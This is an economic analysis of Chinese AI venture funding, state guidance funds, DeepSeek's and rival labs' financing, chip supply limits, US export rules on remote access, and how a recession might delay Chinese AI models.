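Venture investment in Chinese AI fell by two-thirds between 2021 and 2023. The table uses figures from *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, by Tng and George (2026) of the data firm PitchBook.

| Year | AI venture deals, US$ billion | Number of deals | AI's share of all venture money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23.3 | 1,408 | – |
| 2023 | 7.8 | 1,019 | 11.7% |
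| 2024 | 11.0 | 917 | 20.5% |
| 2025 | 10.5 | 1,013 | 19.6% |
| 2026, to 12 April | 9.1 | 286 | 38.1% |

After 2023, AI attracted venture investment more successfully than other sectors. The shares in the table imply that venture investment in everything else fell from about US$59 billion in 2023 to US$43 billion in 2025. These figures are rough. PitchBook lists a US$700 million round for DeepSeek in August 2025, but *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company took no outside venture capital before 2026. Another data firm, GlobalData, found that total venture funding in China fell by about 32 per cent in the first three quarters of 2025 (*China VC funding faces challenges as deal value plummets in Q1-Q3 2025*, Chine Magazine). PitchBook's figures imply almost no change for the year.

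In the first 15 weeks of 2026, AI start-ups raised almost as much as in all of 2025. They signed deals at about the same pace as in 2025, but the average deal was about three times as large.

The boom continued after April. IT Juzi, a Chinese data firm, counted more than 300 billion yuan (about US$44 billion) of AI financing in the first half of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸上半年AI融資市佔近五成*. That was more than in all of 2025 and almost half of the whole market. IT Juzi evidently counts many deals that PitchBook leaves out. KPMG puts total venture investment in mainland China at US$27.2 billion for the third quarter, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源*. KPMG's figure excludes DeepSeek's second round, since the largest deal worldwide that quarter was US$5 billion.

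The best-known start-ups can now dictate terms to investors. Cong Yonggang, an investor at Fosun, told a business forum that companies quote one price for signing within three days, another for signing within seven days and another for signing within a month.

Investors kept funding AI during the slowdown of 2026, but most of the money for model developers went to a few companies, above all DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot. The value of early-stage AI deals had already fallen from US$10.4 billion in 2021 to US$3.3 billion in 2025. American recessions also hurt early-stage companies most, and China's weak economy may already be hurting the laboratories that would have challenged today's leaders in a few years.

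It is also unclear how long investors can keep investing at this rate. Venture funds in Asia raised US$32.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with US$51.6 billion in all of 2025. Yet venture investment in Asia exceeded US$84 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone. Money that funds raised in earlier years may cover part of the gap. Much of the rest comes from ordinary companies, which invest their own profits and would have less to invest in a recession.

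### How the state became the main investor

Deals with foreign investors fell from 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture investment in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Tng and George also find a decline, but from a much lower peak of 9 to 10 per cent for AI, so they must define foreign participation differently. Many American firms left before a US order banned some investments in Chinese AI and required investors to report others. The order was issued in August 2023 and took effect in January 2025. Funds that raise dollars collected nearly 14 per cent of the money for Chinese venture capital in 2021 and barely 1 per cent by early 2025.

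Private Chinese funding also shrank. New rules in 2018 restricted the wealth-management products that had been its largest source. In 2021, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and forced the ride-hailing company DiDi to leave the New York stock exchange, which made investors doubt that they could sell their shares at a profit. By 2024, venture funds were raising the least money in almost a decade, and Wang reports that state-owned investors supplied 82 per cent of it. Their share rose largely because other investors had pulled out. Policy in Beijing and Washington caused much of the slump, so it is a poor guide to what a recession alone would do.

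State money mostly reaches start-ups through government guidance funds. According to Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, a government sets a target size for the fund and puts in 20 to 30 per cent to attract other investors. For example, a city that wants a fund of 10 billion yuan might provide 2.5 billion and look for the rest elsewhere. In practice, Luong says, much of this outside money often comes from state-owned companies and state banks.

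Guidance funds have collected commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan over two decades, and nearly a quarter of their capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. But a commitment is a promise to pay when the fund finds something to invest in. A city that has lost its income from land, or a state-owned company whose profits have fallen, may not be able to keep that promise. Local guidance funds are therefore likely to invest less in a recession, even if Beijing wants them to invest more.

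Central government funds are more dependable but fairly small. In January 2025, the industry and finance ministries set up a National AI Industry Investment Fund of 60 billion yuan for young companies, from suppliers of computing and data to makers of robots. Later that year, the central government added a venture fund of 100 billion yuan, which also covers quantum computing, medicine and other fields. The whole AI fund is less than half of what Tencent paid out, mostly for computing, in the third quarter of 2026. It could keep several small laboratories running for a year or two, but it could not pay for several frontier developers.

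State guidance funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, but Wang finds that their real horizons are usually much shorter, because national managers pass the money to regional funds and private firms, which make the investments. Managers of state money can also be blamed for losses, so they have reason to prefer companies that already look successful.

Many Chinese investment contracts, with both state and private funds, contain a redemption clause. It obliges the start-up, and sometimes the founder personally, to buy the shares back with interest if the company has not listed on a stock exchange by an agreed date. This makes the investment partly a loan. At 8 per cent compound interest, a start-up that raised 100 million yuan would owe 147 million after five years. Fewer companies can list in a recession, so many of these payments would fall due when start-ups could not make them. Beijing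 has been pressing state funds and banks to accept more risk on technology, but a fund manager under financial pressure could still use the clause.

### Do state funds choose good companies?

Luong describes corruption, waste and poor coordination in guidance funds. Many regions set up AI funds although they had few local AI companies to invest in. These are serious problems, but they don't settle whether the state chooses worse companies than private investors, who also lose money on many start-ups. A fair test would compare what state-backed and privately backed companies produced years later, using companies that looked equally promising when funded. Loan records from China's 2009 stimulus suggest that the state chooses worse, because credit moved towards less productive firms. But this evidence may not apply to venture funds, which are supposed to take risks, because the banks were looking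 for safe borrowers.

About 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years, which some Chinese financiers see as a sign of a bubble. Wang partly defends the system, arguing that what looks like a bubble can be industrial policy, in which the state pays for many companies so that a few strong ones emerge. Beijing, Wang argues, used state capital in the same way to build its solar and electric-car industries. This approach may work less well for frontier AI, because a successful laboratory has to pay for a larger model almost immediately, while a successful solar company can sell much the same panels for years.

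DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that state venture capital works. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, used his hedge fund, High-Flyer, to pay for the models that made the company famous. The national AI fund bought shares in 2026, when investors valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan and its quality was already widely recognized.

### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising about 50 billion yuan. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion of that, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The round valued the company at 400 billion yuan including the new money, so the 50 billion bought one-eighth of it. The largest outside backers were Tencent, which considered investing about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL, with about 5 billion.

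The terms were very favourable to Liang. Investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that he manages, so he controls the votes attached to their DeepSeek shares, and they cannot sell for five years. The only exception was the state's national AI fund, which bought shares directly and kept its voting rights. The fund is also exempt from the lock-up, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, although it exists to provide patient capital. Reuters reported these terms but could not independently verify them.

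The lock-up protects DeepSeek well in a recession. Its investors cannot withdraw their money before 2031, and they cannot force Liang to give up expensive research for quick profits. He told them before they invested that he cared more about basic research than short-term profit. But the terms do not oblige them to invest again.

DeepSeek's investors invested again within months. The company started a second round in July, hoping to raise 50 billion yuan. By October it had offers of about 100 billion at an unchanged valuation of 500 billion before the new money, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*. That amount would buy about one-sixth of the company. CATL planned to add another 10 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* puts the final total at nearly US$16 billion, or about 106 billion yuan.

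The Information also reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part in the second round. In the first round, Liang, Tencent and CATL supplied about 35 billion of the 50 billion yuan, if Tencent and CATL invested the amounts they were considering. The national AI fund could then have invested at most about 15 billion, for a stake of less than 4 per cent in DeepSeek. Even with voting rights, the fund could not have outvoted Liang, so the state's influence would have come from its other powers over the company.

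DeepSeek raised a total of about 150 billion yuan in six months, two and a half times the size of the national AI fund. That should be enough to sustain it through an ordinary recession, but it would not pay for data centres on the same scale as those of the technology giants. Tencent paid out about as much in a single quarter. DeepSeek's funding also depends on how its backers' businesses are doing. Tencent is already spending more cash than it takes in, and CATL's contributions depend on its battery business.

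DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a possible listing on the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology companies, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*. The company is aiming for early 2027.

### Zhipu, MiniMax and the stock market

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax listed there the next day (Semafor, *Chinese AI unicorns go public*, 2026). For several months, investors bought their shares with little regard for price. In mid-June, Zhipu was worth more than DeepSeek and Moonshot combined. The June values below come from Jiang.

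| Laboratory | Value in June 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | US$95 billion | Shares 81% below their June high in October |
| DeepSeek | US$59 billion | About US$90 billion in October, including new money |
| Moonshot | US$30 billion | US$35 billion, and seeking US$50 billion |
| MiniMax | US$17.7 billion | Shares below their listing price in October |

City News Service wrote in November that both listed companies' shares had fallen to roughly one-tenth of their highs. That is about right for MiniMax, whose share price peaked in March at seven and a half times the listing price, so by October it had lost at least 87 per cent. Zhipu's shares were still at about one-fifth of their high in October, and to reach one-tenth they would have had to lose almost half of their remaining value within weeks. They were volatile enough for that. On the morning of 24 November they rose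 15 per cent and then fell below the previous day's price, and the next day they dropped by more than 11 per cent, according to 东方财富网's *港股大模型股震荡走低 智谱跌超11%* (2026).

China's economy does not seem to have been the main cause of the fall in the start-ups' shares. Mint blames price cuts, strong competition from American models and DeepSeek, and the prospect that DeepSeek and Moonshot will list and attract the same investors. MiniMax's shares fell even though it earns most of its revenue abroad. Early investors will also be free to sell about 178 million Zhipu shares in January 2027. At the 24 November price of HK$329.4 reported by National Business Daily, these are worth almost HK$59 billion, about 20 times the value of the shares traded that morning.

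Zhipu and MiniMax keep the money they raised when they listed, even if their share prices fall. But if they need more, they have to issue ten times as many shares to raise the same sum at one-tenth of the price. A low share price also makes it easier for rivals to hire staff who hold shares or options.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have so far avoided the fall in value that hit their listed rivals, partly because their own shares don't trade daily. DeepSeek's valuation stayed at 500 billion yuan from July to October while those rivals' share prices were collapsing. Once DeepSeek lists, it will be exposed to the same swings.

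Regulators also affect when a company can list. In August 2023, Chinese authorities slowed new listings on the mainland to support falling share prices, since new shares compete with existing ones for buyers. In early 2026, they were speeding up AI and chip listings, but in November 2026 state funds were again buying shares to stop a fall. If the market keeps falling, the regulator may make start-ups wait to list, though it would probably make an exception for a company as prominent as DeepSeek.

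### Which laboratories would a recession threaten?

China has more than ten AI laboratories, and Alex Liu, an analyst at Bank of America, expects that number to fall even without a recession. He says it is hard to tell which will survive. Survival depends only partly on how much money a laboratory has now, because one with a popular model can raise more even in a bad year.

The most exposed start-ups are probably those that have neither listed nor raised a large sum recently. Baichuan, for example, has only one entry on PitchBook's list of the largest deals, a US$689 million round in July 2024. StepFun looks safer because it raised US$567 million in January 2026 and investors have stayed interested since. Moonshot raised US$3.5 billion in the third quarter, so it should have time, but the high valuation it wants is a risk. City News Service's *DeepSeek Nears Massive 100 Billion Yuan Funding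 Round* reports that Moonshot is seeking a valuation of US$50 billion in its last round before listing, five times its January valuation. If investors valued it at half that, it would have to sell twice as large a share to raise the same money or train on a smaller budget.

Zhipu and MiniMax could survive for some time on the money they have, but they have become cheap enough to attract buyers. MiniMax's foreign customers would protect it from a recession confined to China, but not from the end of the global AI boom.

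There may be fewer mergers than the number of weak laboratories would lead one to expect. The obvious buyers are the technology giants, but Alibaba and Tencent are already short of free cash. Buyers also have little reason to acquire a laboratory for an open-weight model that anyone can download. A rival can often hire the researchers and take over the computing contracts instead, leaving investors with a company that has little of value. Closures of this kind would hurt those investors more than they would hurt Chinese AI.

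The state would probably gain influence in any long downturn. It became the main source of venture money in 2024 because other investors withdrew, and this could happen again without any new plan in Beijing. Luong notes that the state can also exert influence without owning shares, through subsidies, government contracts and signals to private investors about which industries it favours. A city might rescue its local laboratory on condition that it stays there, or a ministry might arrange a merger to concentrate scarce chips in fewer companies. DeepSeek has enough money to refuse such offers for now, but a smaller laboratory with three months of cash left would have to accept almost any terms.

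## Is China held back more by money or by the supply of chips?

A recession would leave China's AI developers with less money, but they would get fewer chips only if money limited their purchases. The input whose shortage limits progress is called the binding constraint, and more of any other input changes little until that shortage eases.

The largest buyers seem to have been short of chips in 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, ByteDance and Alibaba applied to the US government for 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the government returned every application without acting on it. At an assumed US$30,000 each, the chips would have cost about US$34 billion, a third of what China's four largest technology companies were expected to invest in 2026. Companies may apply for more chips than they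 expect to get, but they are unlikely to have asked for so many if they could not pay for them.

### When a smaller budget buys the same number of chips

Suppose China can get only 100,000 chips this year, and Chinese companies have 20 billion yuan to spend on them. If the companies bid against each other, the price will settle at about 200,000 yuan a chip. If a recession cuts all their budgets by 10 per cent, the price will fall to 180,000 yuan, and the companies will still get 100,000 chips while the sellers receive 2 billion yuan less.

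If the seller charges a fixed price instead, then

*chips bought* = the smaller of *budget* / *price* and *chips available*

At 150,000 yuan each, a budget of 20 billion yuan would pay for about 133,000 chips. The companies can spend only 15 billion of that, so their budgets could shrink by a quarter before they bought fewer chips.

This reasoning fails if only one company's budget shrinks, because its rivals then buy the chips it would have bought and China as a whole loses none. The reasoning also fails if sellers can easily find customers elsewhere. The rent for an Nvidia B300 chip rose from US$4.55 an hour in late 2025 to US$7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. When new US rules then drove Chinese customers away, the rent fell only 7 per cent, and data centres in Asia began offering their spare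 capacity to Americans. A Chinese company with 10 per cent less to spend on renting such chips would therefore get nearly 10 per cent fewer.

Money also matters when the best chips are scarce, if companies can buy worse ones instead. A company that can't get enough Nvidia chips may spend the rest of its budget on Chinese ones, even though they cost more for the same computing. A budget cut would then reduce its purchases of Chinese chips.

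Shortages can also end quickly. In 2023, one leading Chinese technology company paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices for scarce chips. ChinaTalk reported that by September 2024, many developers had stopped training new models, and renting Nvidia chips was cheaper in China than in the United States. A recession could also end a shortage if it caused many developers to give up training models.

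### How much computing does China have?

The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's top speed with that of Nvidia's 2022 H100. The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026.

| Source | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
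| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The unit measures only arithmetic speed. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, counts as about one-seventh of an H100, but its large amount of fast memory may make it better than an H100 at running trained models. Few outsiders have tested whether Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds, so the count may overstate their performance.

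Estimates for late 2026 are higher but still far apart. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented capacity to reach the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that the institute expected rented capacity to make up about 24 per cent of China's total by the end of the year. Together these figures imply a total of a little over 4 million. ChinaTalk puts rented clusters at roughly 1.2 million and all rented capacity at about a fifth of the total, which implies a total of some 6 million if nearly all rented chips are in large clusters.

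China's official figure for the end of September is 2,592 exaFLOPS. That equals only about 2.6 million H100s if it counts 16-bit operations, as the official figure for June 2025 did, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). The September figure should be lower than the other two because it covers only computing inside China and presumably omits many smuggled chips.

Comparisons with the United States vary just as much. Tao cites estimates that the United States had about five times as much AI computing as China in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says 16 times as much. That figure seems to cover only training compute, since Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the same number for training.

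Money explains part of the American lead. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that large American technology companies would invest US$764 billion in 2026 and Chinese ones US$102 billion. With about an eighth of the money, Chinese companies would add much less computing than American ones even if they could buy any chip. China's six leading AI companies also earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. But Chinese companies spend less partly because of the chip shortage. They would probably invest more if they could buy better chips, and they would earn more if they had more computing to sell.

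### Imports depend on two governments

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were just within the limits, but the United States restricted those too a year later. Nvidia then sold China about 1.5 million H20s, which are much slower, before the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. The United States has since been willing to license the H200, which does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20. ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its April count because their legal status was still unclear.

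Beijing also limits chip imports to give Chinese chipmakers a market. The Institute for Progress suggests that some of these limits may be a way to bargain for better American chips. Legal imports depend mainly on American and Chinese decisions about trade and security, so a Chinese recession would have little direct effect on them.

Smuggling adds to the supply, but the amount is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

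### Why China can't simply make more chips

SMIC makes most of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100.

SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, so it makes fine circuits with older machines, and more of its chips fail. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) estimate that its yield, the share of chips that work, is below 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC in Taiwan. For example, if a silicon wafer costs 120,000 yuan to process and holds 60 chips, cutting the yield from 90 to 45 per cent raises the cost of each working chip from about 2,200 yuan to 4,400 yuan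 and halves the number the factory produces. SMIC's yield may have improved since that estimate in mid-2025.

Memory is now a tighter limit. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it working. Huawei relied on HBM from South Korea's SK hynix until American controls restricted such sales. Epoch AI calls HBM the key bottleneck in Huawei's production and does not expect China to make enough of it for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. While HBM remains scarce, giving SMIC more money would do little for AI, because the extra processors would lack the memory they need.

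Huawei also got processors from TSMC, which it is unlikely to be able to do again. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend processors for companies secretly acting for Huawei, before it discovered one such company and cut off its supply.

Weak software makes Chinese chips harder to use, especially for training. Developers complain that Huawei's programming tools are unstable and badly documented. Of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in Epoch AI's data, over 90 per cent were trained on Western chips. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to run finished models on Huawei chips and keep Nvidia chips for training, so a shortage of Nvidia chips affects new models more than existing services.

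Some Chinese-designed chips are made in factories abroad. The US rules of November 2026 make it harder for TSMC and Samsung to accept such orders, and both have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. If ByteDance and Baidu turn to SMIC instead, they will compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited capacity.

State projects depend most on Chinese chips. When central planners limited new data centres in 2024, they allowed exceptions for centres in the official hubs if they used Huawei chips. China Mobile used Chinese chips for about 85 per cent of the computing it built that year. In late 2025, regulators reportedly told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips. If Beijing spent more on computing in a recession while Chinese chip factories were already at full capacity, the extra spending would mostly raise the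 price of Chinese chips or divert them from private companies.

### The US rule on data centres abroad

Renting computing abroad used to be a legal way around these shortages. The US government had long advised that providing computing capacity was a service its export rules did not cover, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. A supplier now needs a US licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad if it knows the centre will provide significant computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*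 (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts as roughly 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s.

Linked data centres count together towards the threshold, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the chips among them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a data centre can't or won't tell its chip supplier who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

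Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". The bureau will decide each application individually. The rule exempts computing that only ranks or recommends products and content. Separately, it requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the buyer belongs to an American company. As written, it does not cover data centres inside the United States.

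WilmerHale notes that the bureau had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Opponents could use this if they challenge the rule in court. The rule is also interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

The rule threatens some of China's best computing. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters make up a third of the capacity China can use to train the most advanced models. Much of China's other computing is too scattered or too slow for that. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected rented capacity to almost triple by the end of 2027, to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s.

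Chinese companies responded immediately. Tencent is leaving some of its prepaid computing contracts, and its president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to Sinica Podcast. Tencent may recover some of the money, but it will have trouble finding equally good computing to spend it on.

The shortage of chips has also made loans harder to get. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that banks have delayed four loans, together worth US$7.8 billion, to Asian data centres that serve Chinese technology companies. The lenders became cautious even without a Chinese recession, because they no longer know whether the data centres will be allowed to get the chips or serve the customers they need to repay the loans.

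How much capacity China loses depends on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 per cent of rented computing that the rule stops delays the growth of China's frontier computing by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay it by five or six months. The exemption for recommendation systems could matter a lot, because the company that runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, which runs some of the world's largest recommendation systems.

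### How a slump would reach chipmaking

The first year of a recession would probably have little effect on China's output of AI chips, because the factories already have their machines and buyers want more chips than Huawei can deliver. Weak consumer spending might even raise output slightly. SMIC also makes the processors for Huawei's phones, and if people bought fewer phones, SMIC could use some of that capacity for Ascend chips, though Huawei would still need memory for them.

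China's memory makers also have some protection from a slump at home, since world prices for memory are very high. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory for computers, can use the profits from these prices to expand its HBM production. But it may prefer to make ordinary memory while it is so profitable.

A recession could seriously reduce chip output in three to five years, because that output depends on factories and machines that companies have to order now. The most secure source of money is the third national chip fund, which Beijing set up in May 2024 with a planned capital of 344 billion yuan. China's six largest state banks promised 114 billion of this, and the finance ministry is the largest single shareholder. The fund can invest through several bad years, but its entire capital is about half of what the four big technology companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. The banks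 said in 2024 that they expected to pay their contributions over ten years, so much of the money may not have arrived yet.

Ordinary bank loans would probably also continue. During the 2009 stimulus, Chinese banks favoured state-owned borrowers, and lenders may assume that Beijing would not let SMIC or CXMT fail. Local governments are a less reliable source of funding. Many have helped pay for chip factories in their cities, but their income from land sales has collapsed.

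Chip companies also raise money on the stock market. Moore Threads and MetaX, two designers of AI chips, listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and investors paid several times the issue price on the first day. Investors may be less eager to buy such shares during a long fall in the market. Small designers would suffer most, because they have neither Huawei's profits nor a rich parent company.

SMIC's low yields also raise the cost of each working chip. Customers can cover that cost through higher prices, the government through subsidies, or shareholders through lower profits. Blablová and Rahman argue that these chips need state support to be economically viable. State-controlled companies and the earlier national chip funds are among SMIC's main shareholders, and they can probably tolerate poor returns for longer than private investors could. In a long stagnation, however, they would have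 to justify accepting those returns while other state companies and local governments also needed help.

The exchange rate affects how much imported equipment chipmakers can afford. Trade figures for October imply that the yuan rose about 5 per cent against the dollar in a year, which made foreign machines cheaper. A recession could reverse this if investors moved money abroad. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, a US$50 million machine costs 335 million yuan. If the yuan lost 10 per cent of its value, it would cost 372 million. Computing rented in dollars would become more expensive at once, but the effect on chip output would take years. Whether chipmakers can get the most advanced machines depends much more on permission to buy them than on the price.

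Chinese equipment would reduce this exposure to the exchange rate. American Affairs, a US policy journal, describes strong pressure on Chinese factories to use more domestic equipment in commercial production. Unfamiliar machines may lower yields at first, so chipmakers need money to cover the losses while they learn to use them, and that money is easier to find in a growing economy. If a slump lasted five years, Chinese chipmakers could fall behind, as Japan's memory makers did.

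### Would a weak economy free electricity and builders?

A shortage of electricity generation is unlikely to limit Chinese AI. An H100 uses 700 watts. If the rest of the server and its cooling use another 700 watts per chip, a million H100s running all year need about 12 billion kilowatt-hours, just over 0.1 per cent of China's electricity consumption. Based on Goldman Sachs' estimate of their efficiency, Chinese chips would need three to ten times as much electricity for the same computing. Even ten times as much would be little more than 1 per cent of national consumption.

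A slowdown in construction could easily free this much electricity. China makes roughly 1.7 billion tonnes of cement a year, using about 90 kilowatt-hours per tonne. A 10 per cent fall in output would save 15 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which is more than the amount needed to run a million H100s. But power saved at a cement works in one province can only help a data centre in another if the grid has room to carry it. Industry as a whole also hasn't freed any electricity yet, since its output was still growing in October.

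Quick access to power may be worth more than cheap power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than US$500 million over its life, and that its owner should be willing to pay at least double US power prices to open a year earlier. If this holds in China, a slump could help data centres most by leaving closed factories with strong grid connections for them to take over. This is conjecture, and many such factories are probably in the wrong place.

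China is also adding electricity storage, which makes wind and solar power more useful for data centres that run day and night. It had 167 gigawatts of storage in September 2026, and planners want 300 gigawatts by 2030. At the current pace, China could reach that target in 2028.

Builders for data centres should be easy to find. Property investment was 33 per cent lower in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to Sinica Podcast, so many contractors need work. They can put up the walls, but fewer of them can install high-voltage equipment or liquid cooling. Cheaper building work would save little because most of the money goes on chips and servers. If the building is a fifth of the total cost and contractors charge 10 per cent less, the whole project becomes 2 per cent cheaper.

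In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian warns against mistaking China's resources for useful AI capabilities. Electricity is a good example, since plentiful power makes it easier to run inefficient chips but doesn't give SMIC better machines or Huawei more memory.

### Which shortage limits whom

ByteDance and Tencent are short of chips more than money. Both can still borrow, and Tencent is giving up computing that it had already paid for. An ordinary recession would therefore only slightly reduce their purchases of the best chips, though they might buy fewer Chinese chips as substitutes. Alibaba is closer to being limited by both. It applied for H200s that it could not get, and it spends far more cash than it earns, so a recession could make money its main problem within a year.

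The state telecom operators can pay for more computing, so the supply of Chinese chips limits them more than their budgets do. Poor counties lack the money for it, and many also lack customers for the computing centres they already have.

Most start-ups are limited by money, because they rent small amounts of computing and have to outbid others for it. DeepSeek may be an exception, since it raised about 150 billion yuan in 2026. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies can get these chips only by renting them abroad or smuggling them. If DePue is right, even a well-funded laboratory could lose access to its best computing in February 2027.

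How much the supply of chips holds China back depends largely on what the US government does next. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how many times more computing the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. The looser policy lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. The stricter one enforces US limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws licences for the H200.

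| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between strict and loose controls is most likely. Under strict controls, the success of Chinese chipmaking makes a more than threefold difference by 2030, much more than under loose ones. A short recession would matter little under strict controls, because the technology companies could not spend all their money on good chips anyway. A long stagnation that deprived chipmakers of investment could matter a great deal, although Chinese output may also grow slowly for technical reasons that money cannot fix.

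Looser export controls would make Chinese AI more sensitive to a recession in the short run. Once companies can buy as many good chips as they can afford, a 10 per cent cut in their chip budgets means 10 per cent fewer chips. If ByteDance and Alibaba had received their 1.12 million H200s, they would have had to pay perhaps US$34 billion, and at least Alibaba would have needed outside money for its share.

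## How far would a cut in spending delay Chinese models?

A recession would probably delay China's best AI models by two to four months, and a financial crisis by three to eight. These figures are only rough estimates, because they come from a simple formula and some uncertain assumptions. Chinese models already trail American ones by about half a year, and the delay would add to that gap.

### How computing becomes capability

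Developers train a new model in one large run, but that run uses only a small part of their computing. Researchers first test many ideas on smaller models to decide which to use in the large run. One calculation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts final training runs at about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing.

Developers also use existing models to produce training data. For example, a model might write fifty solutions to a programming problem, and the next model learns from the five that work. Computing also helps after training, because a finished model solves more hard problems if it can work on each for longer.

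If a developer responds to a budget cut by cancelling a large training run, its next model will be late or worse. If it cuts experiments instead, the next model may be nearly as good as planned, but the one after that will contain fewer improvements.

Whitfill and colleagues measured how much training computing matters by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so most of the difference between them comes from computing. The study measured capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. With ten times as much training computing, models could do tasks almost three times as long. The relationship was fairly steady but weakened slightly for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

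### How far behind are Chinese models now?

Most estimates of the capability lag, or how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, are between four and eight months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2, a newer model from Zhipu, also called Z.ai (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index.

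| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the US frontier, all subjects | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, all subjects | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
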